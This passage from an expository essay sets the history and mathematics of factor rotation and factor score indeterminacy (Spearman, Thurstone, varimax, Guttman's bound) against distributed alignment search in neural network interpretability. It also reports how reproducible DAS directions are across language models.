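They also prove the converse. If two loading matrices with m independent columns give the same ΛΛᵀ, one is a rotation of the other. The columns of Λ span what they call the factor space, which is the same for every rotation. So evidence that determines ΛΛᵀ also determines the factor space, leaving only the choice of axes within it undetermined.

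### The same correlations from different abilities

Suppose that a large group of people takes four tests: vocabulary, reading, mazes and jigsaws. Each score has variance 1. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.52 with each other, and so do the two spatial tests. Each verbal test correlates at 0.20 with each spatial test. If every test has a specific variance of 0.48, both of these sets of loadings reproduce the correlations exactly:

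| Test | General | Contrast | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Mazes | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Jigsaws | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

For vocabulary and mazes, for example, the general and contrast factors give 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.20. The verbal and spatial factors give 0.71 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.71, which is also 0.20.

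On the first reading, people differ in a general ability that helps equally with all four tests, and in a contrast, which is their lean towards words or towards shapes. On the second, people differ in verbal and spatial ability, and each test draws mainly on one of the two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the first reading into the second, since the verbal factor is (general + contrast)/√2 and the spatial factor is (general − contrast)/√2. Each person's factor scores, the values the factors take for that person, rotate with the axes. Testing more people would not show which reading is right, because both predict the same correlations.

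The example takes the specific variances as known, although four tests are too few to determine them. The four variances and six covariances of the scores give ten equations, but there are eleven unknowns, counting eight loadings and four specific variances and subtracting one for the rotation. Anderson and Rubin prove that four tests never determine ΛΛᵀ for two factors, and that five are enough under a mild condition on the loadings.

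### Spearman against Thurstone

Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single factor, which he called g, is common to all intellectual tasks. His evidence relied on a condition on sets of four correlations, called tetrads. If only one factor connects four tests, the product of the correlations within two pairs of tests must equal the product of the correlations across the pairs. In the example, these products are 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27 and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so one factor isn't enough.

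Louis Leon Thurstone, who generalised the method to any number of factors, thought this condition settled a narrower question than Spearman supposed. It can show whether one factor is enough, but if more are needed, it can't show which of them to call g. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), he pictured each trait as a point on a ball, with correlated traits close together. The correlations fix the distances between the points but not where to draw the axes through the ball, a choice Thurstone called "an arbitrary matter".

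Thurstone's best case was a set of twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. Thurstone found that two factors accounted for the correlations and that the tests formed two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone answered that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and attribute the remainder to a perceptual factor.

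Our four tests show that he was right about the arithmetic. If we place the g axis through the spatial tests, mazes and jigsaws load 0.72 on g and zero on a verbal remainder, while vocabulary and reading load 0.28 on g and 0.67 on the remainder. These loadings also reproduce every correlation perfectly, as do the ones we get by placing g through the verbal tests and leaving a spatial remainder.

Thurstone still proposed to define abilities, for the time being, by clusters of tests, which stay where they are when the axes turn. In our example, the angle between the two clusters is 67 degrees whichever axes we choose. He also argued against putting an axis through the middle of the tests, where a general factor would naturally go. Every other axis must then have negative loadings, like the contrast factor in the table, and he found negative abilities hard to interpret. But this argument is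 psychological, so someone who sees nothing odd in a leaning towards words at the expense of shapes can reject it without disputing any of the correlations.

### Simple structure

Thurstone's lasting proposal was to choose the rotation that gives the most zeros. If the factors are real abilities, many tests should not need all of them, so the right axes should make many loadings vanish. He called such a pattern simple structure and in 1947 gave five rules for recognising it, which Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, restates for m factors:

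1. Each test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one of them and not on the other.
4. With four or more factors, several tests load on neither member of any given pair.
5. Few tests load on both members of any given pair.

The first rule defines the pattern. The others require more zeros than the minimum, so that the axes don't depend on one or two tests.

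Thurstone wanted to know whether a simple structure was unique, and wrote that his conditions were "probably" sufficient for this. Anderson and Rubin found the conditions extremely hard to study. They also noticed that the second condition, as originally worded, was impossible to satisfy, because it required m independent rows in a table where setting one column to zero leaves only m − 1 columns.

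If the factors must be uncorrelated, no rotation gives each of the four tests a zero loading. The most zeros any rotation achieves is two, and two rotations achieve it. One puts g through the spatial tests and leaves a verbal remainder, and the other puts g through the verbal tests and leaves a spatial remainder. Counting zeros therefore does not break the tie between Brown's reading and Thurstone's.

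In practice, Thurstone chose the rotation by eye. He plotted the loadings on each pair of factors and looked for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the origin, along which he could place the axes. If the points filled a disc evenly, he found no choice of axes convincing.

### Varimax

Rotating by hand could take weeks or months, and different analysts could reach different answers. Henry Kaiser, who wanted a formula that a computer could maximise, dismissed Thurstone's criteria as "ambiguous, arbitrary, and mathematically unmanageable qualitative rules". His own criterion, varimax, appeared in 1958 and became the most widely used of all. It chooses the orthogonal rotation that maximises

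V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ]

The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in column j. It is large if a factor has some big loadings and some near zero, and zero if the factor affects all tests equally.

For the general and contrast factors, the squared loadings are 0.36 four times and 0.16 four times. Neither column varies, so V = 0. For the verbal and spatial factors, each column of squared loadings is 0.50, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.02 in some order. The variance is 0.24² = 0.0576 per column, and V = 0.115. At any angle φ from the general and contrast axes,

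V = 0.1152 sin²(2φ)

This is largest at 45 degrees, so varimax returns the verbal and spatial factors, whose loadings contain no zeros. Brown's reading has two exact zeros but scores only 0.098.

The analyst gets the same answer every time, but the choice of formula settles the dispute in advance. A factor that affects all tests equally contributes nothing to V, so varimax works against any general factor of the kind Spearman had in mind. An older criterion, quartimax, has the opposite tendency. It maximises the sum of all λᵢⱼ⁴, which is equivalent to maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each row. According to a commentary on his Psychometrika paper, Kaiser objected that quartimax simplifies the tests and ignores the factors, so every test may end up with its large loading on the same factor.

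With a small change to the example, quartimax selects a general intelligence factor and a contrast factor, while varimax selects separate verbal and spatial factors. If the contrast loadings are 0.20 and −0.20 instead of 0.40 and −0.40, and the specific variances are 0.60, the correlations are 0.40 within each pair of tests and 0.32 across pairs. The quartimax value is 0.525 for the general and contrast factors and 0.435 for the verbal and spatial ones. The varimax value is 0 for the general and contrast factors and 0.029 for the verbal and spatial ones.

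Kaiser also rescaled the rows so that tests that share a lot of variance with the others don't dominate the rotation. This makes no difference here because all four tests share the same amount. He admitted that he saw no rational basis for choosing among the possible weightings. But he proved that with two clusters of tests, the rescaled solution stays the same when the number of tests in each cluster changes, and he regarded this invariance as more fundamental than simple structure. According to the commentary in Psychometrika, the property fails for more than two clusters, and with two it would hold even if one minimised the criterion instead of maximising it.

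### Factors that correlate

Varimax and quartimax keep the factors uncorrelated. Thurstone came to think that real abilities were probably correlated, as height and weight are, so he allowed the axes to meet at angles other than 90 degrees. In this method, called oblique rotation, the analyst replaces Λ by ΛA and f by A⁻¹f, where A is any invertible matrix that leaves each factor with variance 1.

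An oblique rotation of m factors has m(m − 1) free angles, twice the m(m − 1)/2 of an orthogonal rotation, because each axis can rotate independently. With two factors, there are two free angles instead of one.

In the example, the second angle lets us put one axis through each cluster. Every test then loads 0.72 on its own factor and zero on the other, which removes the tie. The two factors correlate at 0.38, the cosine of the 67 degrees between them. No orthogonal rotation gives a table this simple, but the relation between the two kinds of test remains. It now appears in the correlation between the factors instead of in the small loadings.

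A general factor can in turn explain that correlation. If a second-order factor contributes equally to verbal and spatial ability, it loads 0.62 on each ability and, through them, 0.45 on each of the four tests. Thurstone later accepted a second-order g of this sort. The same data therefore give no general factor under an orthogonal rotation to separate abilities, but give Spearman's factor again when the abilities are allowed to correlate.

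The extra freedom also meant that early computer programs for oblique rotation often ended in what Browne calls factor collapse, in which the correlations between factors rose towards 1 until the axes coincided. Robert Jennrich and Paul Sampson solved this in 1966 by simplifying the loadings directly instead of working on an intermediate set of axes, as earlier programs had.

### Loadings fixed in advance

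An analyst can also state before the analysis which tests do not depend on which factors. Anderson and Rubin give a condition under which this determines the rotation, even when the factors may correlate. With m factors, each factor needs at least m − 1 tests known not to depend on it, and the loadings of those tests on the other factors must have rank m − 1. With two factors, one such test per factor is enough if it loads on the other factor. In our example, it would be enough to know that vocabulary needs no spatial ability and that mazes need no verbal ability.

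*A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis* (Jöreskog, 1969) made this a general procedure. The analyst fixes any chosen parameters at any chosen values, and the program estimates the rest by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values under which the observed scores would be most probable. If the analyst fixes more than the minimum, the data can contradict the hypothesis. Fixing all four zeros of the oblique solution leaves four loadings and one factor correlation to explain six correlations between tests. The correlations must therefore satisfy one condition, which real data could violate. The correlation of vocabulary with mazes times that of reading with jigsaws must equal the correlation of vocabulary with jigsaws times that of reading with mazes. With the zeros fixed, the analyst also no longer has to assume the specific variances, because the correlations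 determine the loadings. For example, the squared loading of vocabulary must be 0.52 × 0.20/0.20 = 0.52.

But confirmatory analysis doesn't settle the disagreement between Brown and Thurstone. Suppose that one researcher fixes the zeros for two correlated abilities, another for a spatial g with a verbal remainder, and a third for a verbal g with a spatial remainder. All three hypotheses imply the same condition on the correlations. If the data meet it, each researcher obtains one definite rotation and an excellent fit. The researcher's beliefs about the tests determine the rotation, and some errors in those beliefs don't affect the fit.

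### Is the chosen rotation real?

Statisticians usually treat the choice of rotation as a convention. Rotation changes how the factors are described but not how well they fit the data, so it may make them easier to interpret but can't make them truer. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould applied this reasoning to g, the general factor of intelligence. He argued that if g appears under one placement of the axes and disappears under another that explains just as much, we can't conclude that g is a real thing in the head.

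John B. Carroll, who had devised the first formula for simple structure in 1953, disagreed. In a review of *The Mismeasure of Man*, Carroll (1995) grants that no rotation loses information about the correlations, but holds that placing the axes correctly "in a sense adds information". Correct placement specifies how much each test measures each factor, on the assumption that loadings are zero or positive. Carroll also estimates that a higher-order factor such as g typically makes up about half of the variance that a cognitive test shares with others, so the factor has not disappeared. Carroll is right that an assumption can single out a rotation, but whether that rotation is the true one depends on whether the assumption is true, which we can't determine from the correlations.

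A better argument came from a condition on Anderson and Rubin's result. The rotation is completely indeterminate only if the factors are normally distributed or the analyst uses only covariances. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, start from James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that the Gaussian (normal) distribution is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. If the factors are independent and have any other distribution, rotating them changes the distribution of the factor scores, so we may be able to identify the axes from its shape.

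To see how, take two independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It equals 3 for a normal variable and is larger for variables with heavier tails, which are called leptokurtic. Along a direction at angle φ from the first true factor, the score is cos φ·f₁ + sin φ·f₂. Its average fourth power is κ cos⁴φ + κ sin⁴φ + 6 cos²φ sin²φ, which simplifies to

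κ − ½(κ − 3) sin²(2φ)

If κ is 3, the second term is zero and the average fourth power is the same in every direction. If κ is greater than 3, it is highest exactly along the true factors. For example, if each factor is zero for 90% of people and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, κ is 10, and the average falls from 10 along the true axes to 6.5 halfway between them.

Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax, which maximises fourth powers, can find the true axes for any number of factors. If each person's scores are an independent draw, and the factors are independent of each other and all leptokurtic, then the rotation that maximises the expected varimax criterion recovers the true factors up to their order and signs. They also show that any variable that has a finite fourth moment and is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not all of the time, is leptokurtic. This explains why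 Thurstone's habit of looking for zeros and radial streaks often worked, because he was unknowingly checking whether the distribution had the kind of shape that determines a rotation.

Independent component analysis (ICA), which engineers use to separate mixed signals, applies the same principle by searching for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Many versions work whether the tails are heavier or lighter than a Gaussian's, whereas varimax needs heavy tails. For κ below 3, the formula above is lowest at the true axes, so varimax would pick the directions halfway between them.

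Researchers have since applied the principle to neural networks. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) considers two models that represent the same data on a sphere, one rotated relative to the other. If the data cover the sphere evenly, every rotation preserves both the distances and the distribution, so no search without matched examples can identify the right one. If the distribution is lopsided and no rotation preserves it, the right rotation is unique. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies ICA to the hidden states of a small language model and of image models, and compares the resulting alignment with a rotation fitted directly to matched examples.

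So a rotation criterion can find something real, but only if its assumptions hold, and there is good reason to doubt them for mental tests. The theorem requires independent factors, but Thurstone and Carroll both believed that abilities correlate. It also concerns the scores of many people, whereas Kaiser's varimax rotates the loadings of a few tests. Rohe and Zeng extend their result to loadings if these too behave like independent leptokurtic draws, but four loadings per factor are too small a sample. The theorem is better suited to a large collection of texts. When Rohe and Zeng analysed 300,000 New York Times articles by the words they contain, the plots showed clear streaks, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

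Kurtosis close to 3 also causes difficulty because the peak at the true axes is then low and noise can hide it. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) works out how the method's success depends on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis.

Browne describes a case in which the true factors are known. Thurstone computed 26 quantities from three basic measurements of thirty imaginary boxes, and he could rotate to those three factors by hand, knowing what to look for. Varimax and the most common oblique method both fail on these data because their formulas favor axes on which each quantity depends on a single factor, and only three of the 26 quantities depend on a single measurement.

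### How far the comparison with DAS goes

Factor analysis and DAS share some algebra, but it has opposite consequences in each. In factor analysis, enough tests determine the factor space, and the dispute is about which axes to use within it. In DAS, the choice of axes within the subspace makes no difference, and the open question is which subspace to choose. Applying varimax to the 256 columns that DAS found in BERT might make them easier to read, but it would not help us choose between their subspace and the others that pass.

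Factor analysis and DAS also differ in how the number of dimensions is set. The number of factors is a property of the correlations, at least when there is no noise, while the rank of a DAS subspace is a choice. In Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues set the rank by gradient descent, which moves a boundary along the rotated coordinates. Coordinates near the boundary are only partly swapped during training. The rank therefore depends on the loss function and not on the data alone.

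The comparison is much closer when we already know that two variables together fill a certain space and ask which part belongs to each. Geiger and colleagues faced this question when they split the subspace for a word relation into parts for the two words. The AND network is a simpler case. Its neurons are its inputs rotated, so we can treat the neurons as tests and the inputs as factors, with no specific variance. If all four input combinations are equally common, the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and the same is true along any other pair of perpendicular axes. Correlations therefore give no information about the rotation, but swaps confine the direction for x₁ to within a few degrees of the true axis, or to that axis alone if the outputs must match exactly.

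The main advantage of DAS over factor analysis is that it uses interventions. Two rotations of the same factors imply the same correlations between tests, however large the sample, whereas a swap may distinguish two different subspaces. Thurstone saw the value of such experiments and wanted to find out whether training one ability improves another. In our example, if practice raises general ability, maze scores should improve as much as vocabulary scores, but if it raises only verbal ability, maze scores should hardly change.

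The non-Gaussian remedy works less well for DAS. ICA could recover x₁ and x₂ in the AND network from the states alone, because four equally common points at the corners of a square are far from Gaussian. (Varimax would be wrong by 45 degrees, as κ is 1.) But ICA finds how the states vary, while DAS is supposed to find what the network uses. In the three-unit network that copies its input, all variation lies along (1, 0, 1), so any method that uses only the states must choose that direction. It is one of the perfect directions, but the method would still choose it if we changed the output weights to (0, 2, 0), even though the output would then not depend on the input.

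## Can equally good solutions assign different values to the same input?

Even if Brown and Thurstone had agreed on a rotation, they could not have worked out how much of each ability a person has, because test results don't determine factor scores even when every loading is fixed. Two people who accept the same model can therefore rank the same test-takers differently. Psychologists call this factor score indeterminacy and have argued about it since 1928. In neural networks, two subspaces that pass the same interchange test can also give different values for a new input, though the problem is not quite the same because a researcher can observe a network's full state.

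### Scores with every loading fixed

The model x = Λf + ε explains p test scores with m factors and p specific parts, so it has m + p unobserved variables but only p observed ones. According to *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement* (2022), this is why we can estimate factor scores but not calculate them.

The problem is easiest to see with a single factor, where there is nothing to rotate. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, uses four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each score has variance 1, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, for example 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The best prediction of the factor from the tests, in the least-squares sense, is

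f̂ = 0.58x₁ + 0.24x₂ + 0.17x₃ + 0.12x₄

The weights follow from the loadings, so anyone can compute f̂ for any person. But f̂ has a variance of only 0.74, and the factor must have a variance of 1. To make up the difference, we can add any variable u that has variance 0.26 and is uncorrelated with the tests:

f = f̂ + u

Every f of this form satisfies the model. Adding u doesn't change f's covariance with any test, so its covariance with test i is still λᵢ. The specific part of test i is what remains, xᵢ − λᵢf. The covariance between the remainders of tests i and j is rᵢⱼ − λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ + λᵢλⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the tests. Since rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ, this is zero, as the model requires.

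The term u need not have anything to do with ability. We could toss a coin for each person and set u to 0.51 for heads and −0.51 for tails. Then f̂ + u and f̂ − u are both valid factors. Someone with average scores on all four tests is about half a standard deviation above average on one version and about half a standard deviation below it on the other. If we require a normally distributed factor, we can draw u from a normal distribution, and reversing its sign still gives a second version. Without that requirement, as Johnson points out, even the shape of the distribution is undetermined. A skewed u, unlike a symmetric one, implies that a few people have exceptional ability, with no matching group at the bottom.

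We can't drop u and call f̂ the factor, because f̂ is a weighted sum of the tests, and Johnson proves that no such sum can be a factor. The factor and the four specific parts have to be five uncorrelated variables, none of them constant, and we can't make five such variables out of four tests. Testing more people doesn't help either, because the indeterminacy remains even when we know the correlations in the whole population, as Steiger (1994) stresses in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*.

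### Guttman's bound

Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how different two versions of the same factor can be, and *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) rederives his result for models with any number of factors. Let ρ be the multiple correlation of the factor f with the tests, the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the tests can have with f. The sum that reaches this maximum is f̂. Because f has variance 1, ρ² equals the variance of f̂, so in Johnson's example ρ² is 0.74 and ρ is 0.86.

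Take two versions, f = f̂ + u and f′ = f̂ + u′. Both have variance 1, so their correlation equals their covariance:

corr(f, f′) = ρ² + cov(u, u′)

The arbitrary parts each have variance 1 − ρ², so their covariance can't be lower than −(1 − ρ²). It reaches that value when u′ = −u. The smallest possible correlation is therefore

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

| Multiple correlation ρ | Variance predictable from the tests | Smallest correlation between two versions |
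|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Peeters pictures the versions as a cone around f̂. Each version makes the same angle with f̂, and ρ is the cosine of that angle. Two versions on opposite sides of the cone are twice that angle apart. At ρ = 0.71 the angle is 45 degrees, so opposite versions are at right angles and therefore uncorrelated.

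Values this low occur in published work. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports multiple correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 for a factor common to all mental disorders, and of 0.65 to 0.80 for the narrower factors that remain after the general one is removed. It describes all of these as acceptable. By Guttman's formula, two versions of the general factor could correlate as weakly as 0.38 if the multiple correlation is 0.83, and 0.58 if it is 0.89. For the narrower factors, the minimum correlation ranges from −0.16 to 0.28. A correlation of −0.16 would mean that people who score high on one version tend slightly to score low on another that fits just as well.

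Peter Schönemann found in 1971 that for uncorrelated factors the average of these minimum correlations doesn't depend on the loadings at all. The tests span p dimensions, so the squared multiple correlations of all p + m unobserved variables, specific parts included, must add up to p. The average of 2ρ² − 1 is then

2p/(p + m) − 1 = (p − m)/(p + m)

With four tests and one factor this is 0.6. Better loadings for the common factor only shift the indeterminacy to the specific parts.

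Guttman's bound is a worst case, however. If the arbitrary parts of two versions are uncorrelated, the versions correlate at ρ², which is 0.74 in Johnson's example, compared with 0.48 at Guttman's bound. Roderick McDonald preferred ρ² as the measure of indeterminacy.

### Is the factor then undefined?

The mathematician Edwin B. Wilson raised the problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. He showed that many different variables could serve as g. Wilson had already tried and failed to explain this to Spearman over dinner at Harvard, and he continued to argue the point in letters and articles for more than a decade.

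If g is whatever satisfies the equations, "how intelligent is this person?" has no single answer. Michael Maraun defended roughly this position in a 1996 article that set off an exchange in *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that the equations are the only criterion for being a common factor, so every variable that meets them is one. In his view, talking about a single hidden ability behind the scores adds a metaphor that the model doesn't contain. A chapter of his unpublished book *Myths and confusions* (2003) is called "The myth of the latent variable model as detector".

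We can build u from any outcome that is uncorrelated with all four of Johnson's tests, such as the coin toss, and get a factor that correlates with that outcome at 0.51 or −0.51. The tests therefore don't determine what the factor is related to outside the tests, which is a more serious problem than imprecise scores. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* points out that score indeterminacy has no direct influence on the estimates of the model's parameters. That may explain why so many users ignore it, but correct loadings don't determine what the factor is.

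An early reply was to use more tests. H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the arbitrary part of g vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. If every test has a loading of 0.6, the correlation between two versions of the factor must be at least 0.38 with four tests, 0.84 with 20, and 0.97 with 100. Peeters proves a more general result, which requires that each factor keep a fixed share of the tests as their number grows and that the tests not become uninformative. With any finite number of tests, an arbitrary part remains as long as every test has some specific variance.

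McDonald and Stanley Mulaik extended this idea by treating the tests in hand as a sample from an infinite domain of possible tests, which together would determine the factor. Steiger objects that nobody can define the domain without circularity, and that indeterminacy therefore disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land". Mulaik had described a series of studies that keep adding tests and check whether the old factors persist. Steiger answers that the factor is then determined only as far as the latest study determines it. If the old factors do not persist, the analyst can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

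Steiger is right about imagined tests, but a real test can rule out a version of the factor. Suppose a fifth test has a loading of 0.7 on the ability behind Johnson's four tests. Its correlation with the first test is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The coin-toss factor explains only 0.42 of this, because the coin is unrelated to the new test, so the new data rule that factor out. Before anyone gives the fifth test, though, we can just as easily imagine one that depends on the coin-toss factor, and each version of the factor has an endless domain of imaginary tests that would confirm it.

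David Bartholomew replied in the 1980s that the critics had mistaken uncertainty for ambiguity. On his view, a person's factor score is a random variable, and we can infer its probability distribution from the tests. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* adopts this view and treats the indeterminacy as eliminated if there are enough tests of a suitable form. Assuming normality, someone with average scores on Johnson's four tests has an expected factor score of 0 and a 95% range of −1 to 1, which covers the middle two-thirds of the population. Peeters agrees that analysts should report this uncertainty, but denies that doing so removes the problem. The expected scores are just f̂, which varies too little to be the factor, and the infinitely many alternatives remain.

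Both camps accept the figure of 0.26 for the unpredictable variance. Bartholomew takes it to reflect our ignorance about one quantity, while Maraun takes it to mean that many different quantities could fit. Bartholomew's reading requires something outside the equations to make one candidate the right one, and sometimes this exists. In an example of Steiger's, the number of fire engines sent to a fire correlates with the damage because both depend on the size of the fire. A variable that mixes the size of the fire with coin tosses might satisfy the same equations, but it would not be the size of the fire, which someone could measure directly. A factor can be a hypothesis that a quantity like this exists. The hypothesis may well be true, but we can't determine anyone's score until we find another way to measure the quantity, and nobody has an independent measurement of g.

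McDonald warned in the 1996 exchange that if indeterminacy is a reason to abandon the factor model, it is also a reason to abandon nearly all psychological measurement, including item response theory, which models answers to individual test questions. That would be a serious consequence, but it doesn't show that Maraun is wrong.

Most practical uses need only f̂. *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* mentions two such uses, choosing people for a job and assigning patients to treatments. It uses the term "factor score predictor" because it is odd to speak of estimating scores that are not uniquely defined. Everyone who accepts the loadings computes the same f̂, and a forecast based on it can be judged by its record. But a good record doesn't show that the forecast works because of the factor. Schönemann and Steiger proposed replacing factors with components, which are defined as weighted sums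 of the tests. A component has a definite value for every person, but the leftover parts of the tests are then correlated, so components don't fully explain why the tests correlate.

### Two readings of one state

A DAS coordinate resembles a component more than a factor. Researchers can record all D numbers in a state, and once they choose a subspace, the coordinates Pᵀh have definite values for every input. There is no u to add, so Guttman's bound does not apply to these coordinates.

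The classical problem does apply to networks whose hidden variables are unobserved by design. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to generate data from a few random hidden variables. Peeters treats the factor model as the simplest network of this kind and argues that posterior collapse, a known failure of autoencoders, is the most extreme case of factor indeterminacy. When collapse occurs, the data contain no information about a hidden variable, so ρ is 0 and Guttman's bound is −1. Two valid versions of that variable can then be exact opposites.

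A language model's width would help determine a common factor in a factor analysis of its neurons, but it does not help with the choice of a DAS subspace. If each of the 4,096 numbers in a state of Alpaca had a loading of only 0.1 on the factor, and the specific parts were uncorrelated, any two versions of the factor would correlate at 0.95 or more.

In the three-unit network that copies its input, the directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 are orthogonal and both pass every swap exactly. The state is x(1, 0, 1), so the value of unit 3 is x. Multiplying the coordinate along the other direction by √2, to put it on the same scale, gives the sum of units 1 and 2, which is also x. The two readings therefore agree on every input. They can differ only on states that the network does not normally produce, unlike two versions of a factor in factor analysis, which can differ on the people who took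 the tests.

Interchange interventions produce such states. Changing x from 1 to 5 by a swap along (0, 0, 1) gave the state (1, 0, 5), and a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gave (3, 2, 1). Unit 3 is 5 in the first state and 1 in the second, while the sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. Neither swap changes the value read along the other direction, although the network responds to both swaps as the algorithm predicts. The same is true of any two orthogonal directions, because moving a state along one doesn't change its coordinate along the other.

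New inputs can have the same effect if they reach the hidden units differently. Suppose the network has a second input z, which was 0 throughout the tests and feeds into one of the three units. For x = 1 and z = 4 we get:

| Unit that receives z | State | Unit 3 | Units 1 + 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 4, 1) | 1 | 5 | 9 |
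| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The four networks are identical whenever z is 0, so no interchange test on the original inputs can tell them apart, and even 100% interchange accuracy doesn't show whether a reading is correct when z is not 0. If the variable is supposed to be x, unit 3 is the correct reading when z feeds into unit 1 or unit 2, and the sum is correct when z feeds into unit 3. If it is supposed to be the value the network passes to its output, unit 3 is correct in two of the three cases and the sum is wrong in all of them.

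How much the readings differ depends on how far the new states move from the tested ones. Suppose x has variance 1 and each hidden unit receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The readings correlate at 0.99 when σ is 0.1, 0.73 when it is 0.5, and 0.41 when it is 1. If the new inputs mainly move the state along (1, 0, −1) instead, one reading rises as the other falls, and the correlation approaches −1. Guttman could calculate a lower limit on the correlation from the loadings because a factor's total variance is fixed. The tested inputs provide no such limit for a network because they don't restrict how new inputs will move its state.

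If the test counts only correct answers, readings can also differ on familiar inputs. In the AND network, the directions that pass all 16 swaps give values between 0.89 and 1.06 for x₁ on the input [1, 1], where the true value is 1. On [0, 1], where the true value is 0, they give values between −0.11 and 0.06. These differences are harmless if we only want to know whether x₁ is true or false, but not if we treat the coordinate as a precise measurement.

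Psychologists can't check which people two versions of a factor disagree about, because nobody can observe u. With a network, however, we can compute both readings on any new input and see whether they match, even without knowing the right answer. A mismatch shows that at least one reading has failed, but a match doesn't prove that both are right, because some changes shift both readings equally. For example, if a new input adds (−1, 2, 1) to the state (1, 0, 1), the result is (0, 2, 2). Both readings are then 2, although x is still 1 and the output is 6.

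## Do repeated searches find different subspaces in practice?

If two readings of a variable can differ on new inputs, it matters how far apart the subspaces found in practice are. Researchers could test this by repeating a search from several random starts and measuring the angles between the resulting subspaces. Few studies seem to have done this for DAS. Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times but reported only the best score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, reports principal angles between DAS subspaces for different tasks and variables. These angles are hard to interpret without repeated runs on one task for comparison, because the subspaces could differ due to the tasks and variables or due to the search.

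### Repeated runs of DAS

In the clearest comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained rank-one DAS on the last state before the output in fourteen language models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The 90 tasks included choosing the right verb form and naming a city's continent. They ran each search from three random starting directions, which were nearly orthogonal because two random directions in 768 or more dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.03 or less. After one pass over the training pairs with the cross-entropy loss, the median absolute cosine between runs was 0.979, which corresponds to an angle of 12 degrees. After ten passes it was 0.995, or 6 degrees.

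The runs also ended near the direction predicted before any training, the top eigenvector of the effect matrix. The median absolute cosine between the trained direction and this eigenvector ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across models. To test whether unfinished training explained the remaining gap, Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the eigenvector and optimised the same loss exactly. The optimum had a median absolute cosine of 0.986 to 0.998 with the directions that DAS had found from random starts. Searches from unrelated starting points therefore reach almost the same direction, which differs slightly from the top eigenvector because cross-entropy doesn't depend only on the mean effect.

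This is strong evidence that the search is reproducible at this site, but weak evidence that the network has only one direction that works. From the same starts, Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained DAS with a squared error that aims at the effect of whole-state patching on each pair. The resulting effect missed that target by a median of only 3%. We can work out how far such a direction must lie from the top eigenvector v₁. Write it as cos β·v₁ + sin β·u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v₁. To first order, its mean effect is

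λ₁ cos²β + (uᵀMu) sin²β

The effect falls fastest as β grows if u is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. If all pairs share the gradient w up to scale, the effect then falls to that of whole-state patching at β = θ/2, where θ is again the angle between w and Δ. Any direction with that effect is therefore at least θ/2 from v₁, or about 40 degrees at the median θ of 79.7 degrees.

Changing the seed moves the learned direction by about 12 degrees or less, while training with a loss that has a different target must produce a direction at least 40 degrees from the one cross-entropy approaches. Patching along either direction usually produces the right answer. Median accuracy per model was 0.96 to 1.00 with cross-entropy and 0.86 to 0.94 with the squared error, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching.

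The squared error also seems to constrain the direction less. Directions found by minimizing it had a median absolute cosine of 0.50 with the first-order optimum of that loss, an angle of 60 degrees, although the effects differed by only a few percent. We would expect this if many directions came close to the target.

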